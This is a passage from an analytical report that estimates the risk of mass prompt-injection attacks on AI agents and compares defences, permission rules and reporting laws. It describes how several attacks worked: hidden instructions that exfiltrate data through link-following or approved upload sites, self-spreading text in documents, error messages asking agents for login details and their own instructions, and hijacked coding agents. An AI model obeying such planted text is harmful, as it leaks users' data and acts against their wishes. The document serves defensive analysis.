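- **Criminals keep paying for injection tools.** Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found such tools on sale in closed forums. Tarre gives prices from about $150 a month for software that writes emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. How reliably these work is uncertain, so buyers who renew for a year would be better evidence than the advertisements. A kit for writing Mac malware went on sale before Flashback, according to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*.
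- **A self-copying instruction spreads outside a laboratory.** In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden text could make Copilot for Word copy it into new documents, and Willison reports that Microsoft had no complete remedy after 144 days. Other agents may be easy to protect. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which a one-paragraph warning almost stopped such text from spreading.
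- **Malicious add-ons for agents find users.** The security company ESET examined 900,000 agent skills and judged thousands of them malicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). The number of people who installed them would be much more informative.

Better test results should lower the estimate, but only if outsiders can repeat them. In July 2026, a company hired by Anthropic tried 720 times to mislead Claude Code while it ran in a mode that checks each action, and every attempt failed. In a separate public challenge, 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. But in August, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that worked 80 per cent of the time. A reader pointed out to Willison that the attack relied more on a malicious archive than on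 planted instructions, but a victim would be harmed either way.

A mass attack could still succeed against an agent that resisted every attempt in a test. If 720 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. To compromise 2,000 agents at that rate, an attacker would have to reach 480,000, and Muse alone has more than twenty times that many users. Zero successes in 100,000 varied attempts would be far more reassuring.

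A change in default settings would be a stronger reason to lower the estimate, since Microsoft's option to block macros had little effect while it was off by default. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a Lockdown Mode that limits ChatGPT's outside connections, so that a planted instruction has fewer ways to send data out. Users have to turn it on, however, and OpenAI's head of security said it was not meant for everyone.

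Years without large-scale exploitation will also become better evidence. If agents with access to mailboxes and payments reach several hundred million people and two more such years pass, those two years should count for more than all the years since 2022, when there was much less to steal.

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal passwords. The case is alarming and shows how easy automation has become, but it should hardly move the estimate because the agents were the criminal's tools rather than the targets.

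A case from early December 2026 is harder to classify. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the service's error messages contained text telling a customer's AI agent to send back the user's login name, the computer's internet address and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied, and another customer could not reproduce the messages. But a criminal who took control of a similar service could send the same instruction to thousands of customers' agents at once, without luring any of them to a web page.

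## What the estimate means for deploying agents

The working estimate is about a 20 per cent chance of a mass attack on AI agents by December 2028. Someone deciding whether to let an agent read a mailbox or pay a bill also needs to know how likely an attack is to reach that agent and how much damage it would do.

### Using the quiet years

Nearly four years without a known mass attack is weak evidence of safety, because even at the higher hazard rate a quiet period that long had about an even chance. The delay is still useful because it gives people time to change designs and defaults before the attacks start. Microsoft didn't block macros from the internet by default until 2022, long after the first epidemic, and the bans on default passwords came after Mirai and don't cover cameras already in use. An agent's permissions are easier to change now than they will be once businesses rely on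 agents that pay invoices without asking.

Many companies have not used the time. VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisation had bought and installed products that filter prompts and detect abuse, and 34.7 per cent said yes. The rest said no or didn't know. The survey is small, and a company without such a product may still have a safe design, for example because its agent can't do much.

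### A rule for granting a permission

A permission is worth granting if

*B* > *p* × *L*

Here *B* is the monthly benefit of the permission, *p* is the chance per month that an attacker succeeds in abusing it, and *L* is the loss if that happens. The mass-attack estimate supplies only part of *p*, because a mass attack would miss many agents and a smaller attack could come at any time:

*p* = (chance of a mass attack × share of exposed agents it compromises) + chance of a smaller attack

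The working estimate amounts to about 0.9 per cent a month. The other numbers in this example are invented. If a mass attack compromises 5 per cent of exposed agents (slightly more than the share of MySpace profiles that Samy's worm altered) and the chance of a smaller attack is 0.005 per cent a month, then *p* is 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000.

The table applies this to a small business. The ranges in brackets come from using 5 and 50 per cent, the lowest and highest reasonable estimates of the chance of a mass attack within two years.

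| Permission (illustrative figures) | Monthly benefit | Loss if abused | Expected monthly loss | Grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | $10 | $500 | $0.25 ($0.08 to $0.73) | Yes |
| Send payments without a limit | $20 | $50,000 | $25 ($7.50 to $72.50) | No |
| Send payments up to $500 a month | $15 | $500 | $0.25 ($0.08 to $0.73) | Yes |

Letting the agent read the calendar would stop being worthwhile only if the risk were 40 times higher. The $20 benefit of unlimited payments falls within the range of expected losses, so whether to allow them depends on a forecast that nobody can make precisely. With a spending limit, the business can decide without a good forecast.

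Expected losses can mislead in two ways. A business that could not survive losing $50,000 should not let an agent make unlimited payments, even if doing so would be profitable on average. And a provider with a million customers could face many of their losses at once. If an attack compromised 5 per cent of them at $500 each, the bill would be $25 million.

The loss a permission could cause also depends on the agent's other permissions. A thief gains little from an agent that can read a calendar but can't send anything out. Adding email gives the thief a way to collect what the calendar contains, so the owner should recalculate the loss for the whole set of permissions each time they add one.

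### Removing one of the three conditions

Willison advises users never to combine private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. He distrusts filters sold as catching 95 per cent of attacks and calls that rate a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of succeeding within fourteen attempts.

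The easiest condition to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out, since an agent that can't see private data or read anything new is not much use. But designers often overlook a route by which data can leave. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a hole that Ayush Paul found in Claude's tool for opening web pages. The tool refused addresses the model had made up, so planted text could not tell Claude to put a secret into an address. However, the tool would follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic closed the hole by blocking those links.

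In January 2026, researchers found a similar problem in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could contact only approved sites, but one of these was Anthropic's service, where an attacker could also have an account. Planted text could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

Meta's "rule of two" lets an agent have at most two of the three conditions unless a person approves its actions. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security calls this rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the conditions. Fogel also warns that lists of pre-approved commands have made some attacks easier, because the agent already had approval for every command the attack needed.

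### Lowering privileges to match the text

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once Cline's sorting agent had read a stranger's issue title, it could have done only what any GitHub user can do, so it could not have run commands on Cline's systems.

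Software can enforce the rule by labelling data, a method called information-flow control. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label. One records whether data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other records who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both. Before each tool call, software compares the labels with a policy, and if the call would break the policy, it blocks the call or asks the user. Planted text can't change this decision because ordinary code makes it, not a language model.

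The drawback is that an agent that has read a stranger's invoice can no longer pay it without a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues report that such defences have cut task completion by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under attack. They consider the comparison unfair because it lets the unprotected agent act freely, whereas real products ask a person before taking important actions. They also counted how many approvals each agent needed. An earlier system with the same kind of protection needed up to 1.9 times as many as their own agent, Prudentia.

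Prudentia asks for fewer approvals partly by letting the user vouch for a text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email also hides an eleventh task and the user overlooks it, the user has approved that too.

Fewer requests may still be safer, because people are bad at checking them. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, would have blocked 89 per cent of the same actions. In the example of unlimited payments, a reviewer who stopped 13.6 per cent of attacks would reduce the expected loss from $25 to $21.60, which is still more than the benefit. A check that stopped 89 per cent would reduce it to $2.75. However, people may take more care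 with their own money than with commands in a study, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

### Separating control from data in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program containing every tool call the task may need.
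2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores whatever the tools return. The planning model never sees it.
3. If a step involves understanding outside text, such as summarising meeting notes, a second model does it. This model has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether the policy allows this use of it.

If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the program reads the calendar, has the second model format the entries and emails the result to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or another step, but it can still change what the boss reads unless a policy prevents that.

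*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
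| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Planted text can change the content of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | A malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text, and the other reads it but has no tools | Planted text can change a value that the reading model extracts, such as an address |
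| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Planted text can change the content of an email |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It protects only against text in the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied these designs to ten kinds of agent. Three of the six suited an email and calendar assistant, but only the dual LLM suited a software engineering agent. Coding agents are therefore among the hardest to protect with these designs, although the Cline attack shows that they need protection.

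### Protection and lost usefulness

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. In every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL, one agent had copied outside text into its instructions to another. The second agent then treated that text as a request from its user. When the researchers made agents pass such text through a separate channel, all 4,745 attacks failed.

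That result does not show that the agents are immune. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were too weak to show how much protection CaMeL adds to the best models. CaMeL also lowered the completion rate on a separate set of 112 professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

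Agents lose far more when they can't know the steps in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan along the way, for example because it reads on a checkout page that it has to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
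|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, which filters outside text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent, which restricts tools | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan it can revise | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with three other models either, so for this kind of work it protects users no better than switching the agent off. But Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need a change of plan, and most real users probably have a mixture. The results are little evidence of how CaMeL would handle a fixed routine, such as a business sending the same report every Friday. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted text, was more promising. It completed 55 per cent of the tasks and followed the planted instructions in 9 per cent of the attacks.

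A planning model can also prepare for surprises by writing alternatives into its program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57 per cent of the leading models' performance. An attacker can't add steps to such a program but may be able to choose which alternative the agent follows. For example, if the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an attacker can get the agent to click on an advertisement disguised as one.

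Many published protection rates are too optimistic because researchers measured them with fixed attack texts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to what works. With GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28 per cent of the adaptive ones succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

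Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work best when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Users can reduce this risk simply by naming the action they want.

These trade-offs are common. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 33 of 41 defences need extra computation and that most can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Companies can limit the loss by applying their strictest rules to only a few agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that confining sensitive tools to particular agents can keep the system as a whole more useful. For example, a business could have a restricted agent pay invoices by a fixed routine and give open-ended research to another agent that has no access to money.

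### Whether to withhold agents from sensitive work

AI Now, a research institute, advises organisations not to use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted software for security problems. Instructions planted in the software made the agents run an attacker's code on the user's machine. AI Now argues that developers can't fix this within the model, and that tired or hurried people can't supervise agents well enough to make up for it.

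Companies that sell agents also expect the weakness to last. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to VentureBeat. Gavish (2026) takes the same view for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. But both companies think they can manage the risk by finding attacks early and updating their products.

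Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools and paid outside researchers. It generates variations of each attack, retrains its models on some of them and tests the defences on the others. It can change fixed rules, such as when to ask the user for confirmation, faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish says attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures.

OpenAI's automated attacker found an email that made an agent write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then released a model trained to resist such attacks, but still tells users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions.

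Retraining does not always help. Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

Neither side claims that an agent can be made immune, so they mainly disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In the deployment rule, updates lower *p* but don't change *L*. If a hijacked agent could shut down a power grid, the possible loss is so large that even a very small *p* is too high. AI Now's advice is therefore sound for any grid agent that reads outsiders' text and can act on it. The advice also has a drawback, because defenders who give up agents may miss flaws that attackers use agents to find.

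AI Now goes further and recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code. This would rule out most coding agents, including those on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing, where an attack would do little harm. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which is more practical. David C also judges case by case, and suggests that a task may not suit a language model if its owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.

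Organisations that do use agents need a way to notice attacks. David C recommends logging tool calls, and possibly everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. Fogel recommends automatic systems that can stop an agent within minutes, and short-lived passwords and tokens. Cline's stolen token still worked about two weeks after the likely theft, and one that expired within an hour would have been useless by then.

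### What companies have to report

No general law requires companies to report prompt injection as such. Their duties depend on the harm, the industry and the country.

In the European Union, a company that discovers a breach of personal data has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The UK has the same rules. The EU's NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing. It requires a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

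Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of connected products, including software, to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. This rule could apply to an agent installed on a user's computer, but the act generally doesn't cover services that run entirely online. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether an attack that emptied a few mailboxes would qualify.

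In the United States, every state requires companies to notify residents after certain kinds of personal data are stolen. Public companies must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

None of these laws requires a company to report planted text that its agent ignored, or to publish the wording of an attack that succeeded. Other companies may therefore learn nothing from an attack on a competitor, even if their own agents would obey the same text.
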